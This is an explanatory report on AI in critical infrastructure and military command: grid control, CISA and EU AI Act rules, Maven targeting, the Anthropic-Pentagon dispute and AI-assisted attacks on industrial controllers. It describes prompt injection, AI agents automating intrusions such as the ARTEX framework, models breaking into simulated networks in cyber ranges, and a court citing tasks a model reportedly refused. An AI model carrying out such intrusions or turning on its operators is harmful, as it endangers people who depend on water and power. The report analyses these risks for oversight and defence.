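At 110°C the factor is 2², or 4, so each night ages the insulation as much as four normal nights. Then, on an unusually warm night, a cooling fan fails and the real temperature passes 125°C. An old protection relay with its own thermometer and a limit set by an engineer opens the breaker. The wind farm drops off the grid at once, and the grid operator has to find replacement power within seconds.

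This outcome is fairly good because the transformer survives. If the owner had removed the relay as redundant, or had connected it to the AI's temperature estimate to avoid buying a thermometer, the insulation might have failed and ruined the transformer.

A simple check would have caught the problem in the first week. The CISA guidance recommends validating AI output against other sensors and setting thresholds for returning a plant to a system without AI. The owner could have compared the AI's estimate with an ordinary thermometer in the oil, and returned to a fixed, cautious power limit whenever the two differed by more than a few degrees.

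The loss of manual skill becomes a problem after the breaker opens, because someone has to work out why it opened, inspect the transformer and reconnect the wind farm safely. If the AI has handled the power flow for three years, the technician on duty may never have done this without it. The AI can't help much either, because its temperature estimate failed.

Language models also sometimes hallucinate, producing false information that sounds plausible. They are open to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document or message. On reliability, the agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". This does not rule out using a language model to summarise maintenance records or draft a work order.

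### Keeping people and old machinery in charge

The fourth and last principle in the CISA guidance covers oversight and failsafes, and starts from the position that "humans are responsible for functional safety". Operators should list every AI component and everything that depends on it, and log the AI's inputs and outputs. The logs should distinguish the AI from human users and other machines, so investigators can tell which one gave a command. Where AI changes control logic, the agencies want points at which a person has to step in. Operators' existing emergency procedures should also cover AI failure, including how to bypass or replace the AI.

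The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies don't know whether existing tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use. Logging every input and output will help an investigator see what a model did, but may not show why.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes four ways to divide the work between people and AI. One grid could need all four in a blackout.

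- **Fully automated.** In the first milliseconds, machines isolate faults and balance loads without human help, within limits and with fallbacks that engineers have set beforehand.
- **Human on the loop.** While the remaining grid is stable, AI runs it and a supervisor can interrupt or take over.
- **Human in the loop.** To restore service, the AI proposes which lines to switch back on, but an operator has to approve each step. Energising a line while a repair crew is working on it could kill someone.
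- **Human in command.** People set the goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalating a problem. If there isn't enough power for both a hospital and a naval port, officials decide which gets it.

Sharma and Pursiainen argue for "bounded autonomy" partly because AI handles some kinds of uncertainty better than others. A model can learn the normal variation in past data, such as how demand changes with the weather, but a crisis may involve something the data doesn't contain. Because electricity and communications networks support so many other systems, the effects of one bad decision can spread widely. Sharma and Pursiainen don't think people are reliable in a crisis either, since stress and too much information narrow their attention and make misjudgements more likely. They conclude that neither full automation nor a simple override button is enough, and that operators should match the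 mode of control to the task.

The principle is persuasive, but the paper offers an argument rather than experimental evidence, so it can't establish where the limits should be on a particular grid. The handover between modes is probably the hardest part. An AI has to detect that it can't handle a situation before it can pass control to a person, and the transformer model in the example never did. The person who takes over may have spent months watching the system work perfectly, and then has to deal with a situation the AI couldn't handle.

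The CISA guidance is more cautious about fully automated operation, advising operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. One reason is that AI may not meet the strict timing that some industrial processes require. The need for speed is therefore a good argument for automation, but not necessarily for AI that learns, since a relay with hand-written logic is already fast enough to isolate a fault.

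### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is legally binding. It classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a "safety component" in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers will have to assess whether such a system meets requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity before they sell it, and report serious incidents afterwards.

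The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people overseeing an AI system to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, override it and stop it "in a safe state". Providers must also help those people stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The law does not require a person to approve each action. Its strictest rule, that two people must separately confirm a result, applies to some biometric identification but not to power grids.

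Some systems are easier to stop safely than others. A robot arm can usually just stop, but a power grid has to match supply to demand continuously, so if the AI balancing it stops, something else has to take over at once. A stop button is only useful there if the operator has kept the older controls working and the staff still know how to use them.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the standards companies needed were late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties. They will apply to infrastructure from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws from 2 August 2028. Machinery, which includes many factory robots, now gets its AI requirements through the machinery regulation, also by 2 August 2028.

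Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. A company that sells even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A grid controller that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale, unchanged, in 2035. The exemption also gives companies a reason not to redesign old products, even if a redesign would make them safer. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

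A good deal depends on what counts as a safety component. Under the amended law, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for things like efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* applies the concept to particular cases, drawing on draft guidelines:

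| Field | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing the signals |
| Electricity | Spotting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Forecasting demand |
| Water and gas | Sensing pressure in a water network | Predicting maintenance on a gas pipeline |
| Data centres | Controlling fire alarms | Predicting network load |

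McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this "a narrow gateway" to the high-risk class. City Brain would be classed as high-risk in Europe, while an advisory grid model like Argonne's might not.

The Commission's examples are not entirely consistent. AI that spots anomalies on a power grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if it informs a human operator who checks the anomalies. In a real control room these could be the same software. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. It accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability, but sees no direct link between the forecast and the harm because people and markets come in between. That is reasonable if people check the forecast. If they stop, the forecast controls the grid in practice, but the law's warnings about automation bias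 don't apply to it.

A virtual power plant with 100,000 car chargers would be another difficult case. Its AI exists to save or earn money, so it may have no safety purpose. But a wrong command could unbalance the grid, so the provider might still have to treat the AI as high-risk.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces this exclusion and the EU's explanation of mixed cases. The Act covers AI sold for both military and civilian purposes, as well as military systems later used for civilian work. It does not apply when armed forces use a covered system for defence.

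The EU AI Act covers AI that controls a city's electricity supply, even if a navy that uses the city's commercial port depends on that electricity too. If the navy buys the same software to run the power supply inside its own base, the Act does not apply. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover such software on American bases either. Its safety therefore depends on whatever other rules the armed forces set for themselves.

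## How far have armed forces automated command and control?

The US military has automated much of the work before an order to strike, from searching video for targets to matching those targets with weapons, but people still give the order. Whether their approval prevents mistakes depends on how much time they have and what information they can see, and armed forces publish little about either.

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to find objects in drone footage. The United States relied on it heavily in Operation Epic Fury, the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

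### From a drone's camera to an order

Suppose a drone films a lorry carrying a missile launcher, parked under trees. The steps below combine two accounts of Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* comes from CSIS, a Washington think tank. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in exercises.

1. **Detection.** A computer-vision model finds the lorry in the video and draws a yellow box around it. No person is involved yet.
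2. **Validation.** An analyst looks at the picture and confirms or rejects the label. This is the first human decision.
3. **Context.** The software puts the lorry on a map with information from radar, satellites and intercepted signals. A language model can summarise reports or look for patterns in thousands of earlier detections.
4. **Selection.** Staff decide whether the lorry is a lawful target and how urgent it is compared with others.
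5. **Matching.** An algorithm ranks the aircraft or missile units that could hit the lorry, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
6. **Approval.** An officer picks an option. As Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes it, the officer then authorises the strike or forwards the package for further approval.
7. **Order and assessment.** The officer sends the order through the same software, and analysts use it afterwards to examine the damage.

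People decide at steps 2, 4 and 6, but the software strongly influences what they decide about. If the vision model misses a second launcher, no yellow box appears and nobody considers it. The officer at step 6 may know the lorry only from a picture, a map and a few lines of text that a model wrote.

Most of the time saved comes from the steps between decisions. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before such software his people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. According to Probasco, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff.

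Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to strike or dismiss a target. If all 20 people in the cell spent all their time on these decisions, each would have 72 seconds per target. That may be plenty of time to reject an obvious tractor, but it is very little to work out whether a building is still a barracks.

Actual use in Iran was slower than that. CSIS reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could have managed before Maven. According to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), Pentagon officials put the campaign's total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or one every four minutes.

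Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in May that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same testimony, *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), he said the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours. Both claims could be true if they describe different stages, since software can match a target to an aircraft in seconds while headquarters take hours to agree on a day's strikes. Neither figure measures how often the targets were correct.

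Maven is spreading quickly. Harper reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered that it become a "program of record", which gives it a permanent place in the budget. The wider effort to connect sensors and weapons across all the services is much less advanced. CSIS cites an April 2025 finding by Congress's auditors that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide it.

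### The American programme

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a memo of 9 January 2026. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered it to become an "AI-first" force and named seven "pace-setting projects". The table lists the projects' purposes from the memo and the progress Stanley reported in May for most of them.

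| Project | Purpose | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try new ways to fight with AI | Semi-autonomous drone swarms in testing |
| Agent Network | AI agents for battle management, from planning to "kill chain execution" | Public launch in June 2026 |
| Ender's Foundry | Simulations for developing tactics | Work under way with the research agency DARPA |
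| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours | Work under way on sharing data |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more "dynamic" | Work under way on sharing data |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for three million staff | 1.2 million users and 60,000 agents |
| Enterprise Agents | A method for deploying agents in office work | Launched |

The largest numbers in the table are for general-purpose tools, which staff use for tasks such as searching the US legal code, so those numbers are poor evidence of automated command.

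Hegseth's instructions on speed may matter more than any single project. The memo requires the department to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how far an AI does what people intend.

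Thirty days is not long to test a model for rare failures. As a rule of thumb, to be 95% confident that a fault occurs less than once in *n* uses, testers need about 3*n* trials without seeing it. To rule out a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses, they would need about 30,000 trials without the fault, or 1,000 a day for 30 days. They would also need to know the right answer in each trial, and to repeat the tests for each new model.

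Agent Network, which the Pentagon unveiled on 25 June, is the project closest to automated command. The Department of War's press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". According to the release, the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. In the lorry example, agents would do more of the work in steps 1, 3 and 5 and pass on the results without being asked.

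MeriTalk reports that the first uses include "predictive targeting". Predictions are harder to check than detections. An analyst can check a detection by looking at the image inside the yellow box, but if an agent predicts that a launcher will cross a certain bridge at noon, the analyst can examine only the agent's reasons.

Army Cyber Command is assigning AI agents to work inside computer networks. Its Task Force Lexington, set up in April 2026, began with a few roles and has since planned an entire cyber protection team of agents. The agents train in an isolated "sandbox" before they work on the Army's real network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that no agent had yet strayed (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). He also described writing guardrails based on what human operators have learned, then gradually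 reducing them.

According to MeriTalk, Eubank told the same audience that a human in the loop safeguarded "all work right now" and that people check each agent team's work daily. A daily check alone would not meet the usual definition of "in the loop", which requires a human to approve each action. A second Army effort, Project Griffin, is designed to give agents more autonomy. They would detect an intruder and respond by themselves within limits that a human operator has set. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover such agents.

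There is a good case for this kind of automation in defending networks, because an intruder's software can spread in the time an officer takes to read an alert, and disconnecting one infected computer is easy to undo. The case is harder to make for attacks on an enemy's systems, which Eubank also listed among the missions that agents support.

Human officers will run the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which is a headquarters for drones. Its mission is to build, buy and use large numbers of cheap unmanned machines, some of which may choose their own routes or targets. Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026 to bring the services' scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027,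 and that the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. A new command of this type needs authorisation from Congress, although the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

### Scale AI's plan

Scale AI, which sells AI systems to the Pentagon, published a plan for "agentic warfare" the day before Hegseth's memo. *Securing America’s Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), a summary of the plan on the company's blog, says that US war plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed.

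One proposal is to use teams of specialised agents. In "agentic alerting", when a crude sensor detects something unusual, the system immediately points a better sensor at it without waiting for an operator. In "agentic planning", agents run thousands of simulations overnight to find weaknesses in a plan. Scale AI is already developing planning tools for the military through its Thunderforge project.

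Simulations could expose a bad plan, but if every run assumes the enemy will defend a port, they won't show what happens if the enemy abandons it. Tadross and Jonker also compare agentic warfare to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for every one by the opponent. The comparison overstates the product's benefit, because a chess piece moves as soon as the player decides, while a brigade that gets its orders three times faster still takes just as long to drive to a river.

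The most consequential proposal is to move commanders from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Being in the loop usually means that a person approves each action, but Tadross and Jonker describe it as manually reviewing every packet of data, which they call a fatal bottleneck. Under their description the change sounds harmless, because it would only spare commanders from reviewing raw data. If it also applied to strikes, the system could carry them out unless the commander intervened. The blog post does not distinguish between these two cases, and Scale has a commercial reason to prefer the reading that includes strikes, because it sells the agents. Scale does say that the systems must respect rules of engagement, and it proposes separating unproven capabilities from those ready for use.

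### China's plans and China's doubts

Tadross and Jonker warn that China is reorganising its forces around "command brains" meant to overwhelm American decision-making. Chinese military writing offers some support for this but also contains a good deal of doubt.

Chinese officers call the kind of war they expect "intelligentized", meaning that AI shapes how forces gather information, plan and fight. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania found that some Chinese military thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human minds, forcing people to hand over more decisions to machines. Kania also found interest in using AI to support command and planning, prompted partly by AlphaGo's victory over a champion at Go.

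The Chinese military has its own reason to want such help. Dennis Blasko, a former US military attaché in Beijing, described in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019) how the military's newspapers criticise officers for "five incapables", meaning that they cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. An AI that suggested sound options would be valuable to a commander who has never fought a war. It would also be dangerous, because an officer who can't judge a situation is less likely to notice when the AI is wrong.

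Chinese specialists are sceptical about the technology too. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for CSET and found concerns about poor military data, vulnerable networks, inadequate sensors and weak testing. The specialists may have raised some of these concerns to get funding, and the articles predate the latest models. But better models would not fix all of these problems, since even a capable planning system would send missiles to the wrong place if it had bad data about where the enemy's ships were.

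The Chinese Communist Party insists on commanding the armed forces itself, which also limits automation. In June 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at the National Defence University had built an AI to play the supreme commander in computer war games, because real senior commanders were rarely free to take part in so many simulated battles. The researchers kept the AI in the laboratory.

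All this evidence concerns what Chinese officers and researchers want, fear and test. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and there is no public Chinese equivalent of the Iran figures. Little evidence therefore supports claims that China's command system is more automated than the American one.

### Israel, Ukraine and NATO

Israeli intelligence officers have described in more detail how people use such systems under pressure. Six of them told Yuval Abraham, who reported their accounts in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was male. The officers also said the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

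The Israeli military disputed this, describing Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and saying that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts agree that the system existed and that a person made the final decision, but they differ on what that person did beforehand, which outsiders can't verify case by case.

The AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a US congressional hearing in September 2026 that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025 for its operational headquarters, and CSIS lists NATO allies among the users. This shows that NATO has adopted Maven, but not that it has used the system to direct combat. European headquarters also use related American software for more routine work. Stanley describes a shared system through which the United States, NATO and the EU coordinate military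 aid and training for Ukraine.

### Does human approval still count?

The simplest argument for automation is the volume of data. According to CSIS, the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Without software, most of those images go unseen, including any that show a school next to a target.

Speed also helps, since a mobile launcher may drive away within minutes. A faster process can even give commanders more time to think, if they use the saved hours for checking rather than more strikes. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. In Iran, however, commanders evidently used much of the saved time for more strikes.

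Supporters also expect automation to reduce errors. Probasco describes the manual process as full of inefficiencies and chances for mistakes, and an error in copying coordinates between eight or nine systems could send a strike to the wrong building. But an army that carries out more strikes could truthfully report a lower error rate while killing more people by mistake. For example, if AI cuts the share of mistaken strikes from 10% to 5% but raises the number of strikes from 100 to 1,000, the number of mistaken strikes rises from 10 to 50.

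*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined civilian harm in Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's models in December 2017. It found that harm had increased and found no evidence that early Maven had reduced it. This weakens the claim that AI would reduce errors, but it doesn't show that AI caused the deaths, because the US government had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017 and does not publish which strikes used Maven.

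Shabibi also describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven correctly detected a vehicle that the American operators had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men in the vehicle died and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they had been driving home from work, but the US military rejected his claim of harm. If Barakat's account is correct, the fatal mistake was a human judgement about who was in the vehicle, and it happened because Maven's detection added to what the commander had to judge during the raid.

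In the worst known error of the Iran war, US forces struck an elementary school in Minab on the first morning and killed at least 175 people, mostly young girls, according to the essay *Kill Chain*. Many people suspected AI, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who had compiled target lists long before the war. If they are right, software that compared old lists with recent images might have prevented the strike. Human approval did not prevent it, however, and a faster system gets through an outdated list more quickly.

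Critics say that approval is becoming a formality. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Mysyshyn said at the September hearing (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A supervisor of several AI systems may lack the information, time or practical ability to challenge them.

Experiments on automation bias support the concern. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 40% of the problems it failed to mention, while students without it missed about 3% of the same problems. When the aid gave wrong advice, many followed it even though the gauges contradicted it.

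*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task, identifying aircraft. Participants received advice from a human or an AI and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. This is a problem for an army that has doubled its number of users in eight months, because many of them will know just enough to be overconfident.

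Neither study tested officers choosing targets in a war. Training might make officers more careful than students, but fatigue and fear could easily make them less so. In one case involving real weapon crews, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and a US aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained their crews to trust the software.

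Two groups of reviewers can follow procedures that look identical on paper, with a human in the loop for every strike, and still let through very different numbers of errors. Suppose a system proposes 300 targets a day and 30 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors let six through, while rushed reviewers who catch 20% let 24 through.

An army could test how carefully its reviewers check targets by slipping known false ones into headquarters exercises, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto luggage scanners to see whether staff notice. It could also record how long each approval takes and how often officers say no. At the hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged Congress to worry less about a system's exact degree of autonomy and to ask how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

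### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who sets the limits

The best-known American dispute over military AI is about who may prohibit particular uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Claude provided Maven's language features. Anthropic's contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. But Hegseth's January memo ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days, and Anthropic refused to accept that language.

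The Pentagon and Anthropic sounded surprisingly close on the uses themselves. Common Dreams reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that current AI could not safely and reliably do everything the military might ask.

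If both meant what they said, the disagreement was over whether a company could keep the two exclusions in writing. "Any lawful use" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because US policy doesn't prohibit weapons that select and attack targets with no further human intervention. The government can also revise its policy at any time, but it needs the company's agreement to change a contract.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank close to President Trump, makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's side that a supplier of critical software creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander needs to know before a battle that the software will work during it. Voters, who can remove a government, also have no say in Anthropic's terms of service.

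The government went much further than ending the contract and buying from someone else, which it could have done. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures and calls the record justifying them "slim".

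The two designations rested on different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In August the California court found that one designation violated the law it relied on and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought Anthropic could influence the model because the company had trained it and could in theory push updates. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version after delivery. The judges also cited tasks the model had reportedly refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

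That reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, since they all train their models and issue updates. The wartime setting probably mattered too. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that, earlier in the case, the court had weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

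On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime, the September decision stands.

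Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". In the interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. These restrictions are broader than the two in Amodei's statement, and they are hard to reconcile with Claude's role in Maven, which the military continued to use in Iran after the talks collapsed.

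SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide AI on classified networks, and Michael has promised that the department will never again depend on a single model. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can replace any company whose terms it dislikes. Some members of Congress have proposed setting limits by statute, which would apply whichever company supplied the model.

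## How could an enemy attack infrastructure that AI runs, or use AI to attack it?

An attacker can use AI to break into control systems that contain no AI. If an operator has put AI in charge of its equipment, the attacker may also be able to turn that AI against the operator, for example by feeding it false sensor readings or by going through the company that supplies the model. Attackers used AI against infrastructure several times in 2026. Attacks through an operator's own AI are still mostly demonstrations, partly because few operators have given AI enough control to make it a useful target.

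### AI-written attacks on industrial controllers

In August 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) and four other US agencies warned of a threat to Siemens S7 controllers, a widely used family of PLCs. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), describes attackers who search the internet for controllers with outdated software or default passwords. The attackers use an AI model and public information to write scripts that connect to the controllers and pass as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory.

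The main danger is that an attacker who can change a controller's set point or program can control the pump or valve it operates. The targeted models include Siemens's safety controllers, which shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. In the earlier example, a separate relay protected the overheating transformer, but a safety controller that an attacker can reprogram may not act when it should.

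The agencies believe AI dramatically reduces the skill and time needed to write such scripts, but they give no measurements. They name no attacker and no damaged plant. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing. The advisory is good evidence that attackers use AI against industrial controllers, but weak evidence of how much it helps them. Even without AI, a skilled person could have exploited every weakness it lists.

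Other attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which AI agents carry out most of an intrusion after a person types in a goal. On 30 November CISA reported numerous incidents involving these frameworks at US government bodies and infrastructure operators, but did not say how many, according to MeriTalk. CISA found that the frameworks use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as earlier attacks, but let attackers work faster and against more targets.

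The best-known framework is ARTEX, which a Chinese engineer released in July for authorised security testing. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes an FBI alert of 13 November, which lists energy among the affected sectors. Some intruders gained administrator access less than three hours after choosing a target. The engineer took ARTEX down in October, but copies are still spreading.

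Speed and scale can matter a great deal even without new techniques. Suppose a team of experts can attack ten utilities a month and gets into three of them. AI agents that attack 1,000 utilities and fail 98% of the time still get into 20. Most of the 20 will be places that no expert would have spent a week on, such as a small town's waterworks. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), similarly argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so obscurity gave everyone else some protection.

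At least for now, the frameworks work fast and generate a lot of conspicuous activity, so defenders have a fair chance of noticing them but not much time to respond. Roth observes that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. That decision is harder still at a waterworks, where shutting down the controls could interrupt the water supply, which is what the attacker wants.

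### Water, freezers and the missing AI

The attacks that did the most physical harm in 2026 have no established connection to AI. On 28 July, Minnesota's technology agency disclosed an attack on more than 30 community water systems. TechRadar reports that it targeted equipment that runs pumps, wells and water towers, not office networks. According to a law enforcement memo cited in SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems*, the attackers wanted to contaminate drinking water by lowering the pressure in the pipes. Low pressure can let dirty water seep in through leaks. The same campaign affected seven states.

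The damage was much smaller than the attackers apparently intended. Minnesota counted a system as affected if investigators confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not anyone lost service (Fortune, 2026). CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026) reports that operators switched to manual control and that one plant was running again in about 90 minutes.

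US intelligence agencies assessed within days that Iran was likely responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). Iran had been at war with the United States since February, which gave it a motive, and US agencies had been warning since April that hackers linked to Iran were breaking into industrial controllers. But the US government had not publicly blamed anyone at the time, and CBS News raised the possibility of a false flag, an attack designed to look like someone else's work. None of these reports mentions AI, and the attackers may not have needed it. The security company Dragos called exposed controllers with default passwords "very low-hanging fruit".

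An attack on France on 11 October was more destructive. Hackers turned up the temperature in commercial fridges and freezers at about 700 sites overnight, ruining food and starting at least 15 fires, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026) adds that the hackers also hit several small hydroelectric plants, with "moderate effects". The French government blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but Iran denies responsibility.

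US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Iran had used "a Chinese model" for the French attack. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) notes that Bessent offered no evidence and that Chinese state media denied the claim. Security experts had told Reuters that the attack looked easy, and some of the fridge controllers were obsolete.

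In the cases where the use of AI is clearer, there is no public evidence of physical damage. Between December 2025 and February 2026, for example, attackers used Anthropic and OpenAI models against a Mexican water utility. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* reports that they got into the utility's office network during an attempted takeover.

One explanation for the limited public evidence of AI in these attacks is that old equipment is so easy to attack that AI adds little. Another is that investigators often can't tell whether AI was used. A fridge that receives a command to heat up has no record of whether a person or a model wrote the script that sent it, so investigators would have to recover the attacker's own files to find out. AI may therefore have played a larger part in these attacks than the public evidence shows.

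### What the models can do in tests

Tests avoid this problem because the examiners know exactly what the model did. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for a model to break into. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results for its two older ranges. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, published on 1 December 2026, gives the results for the newest.

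| Range | What it simulates | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A company network, attacked in 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

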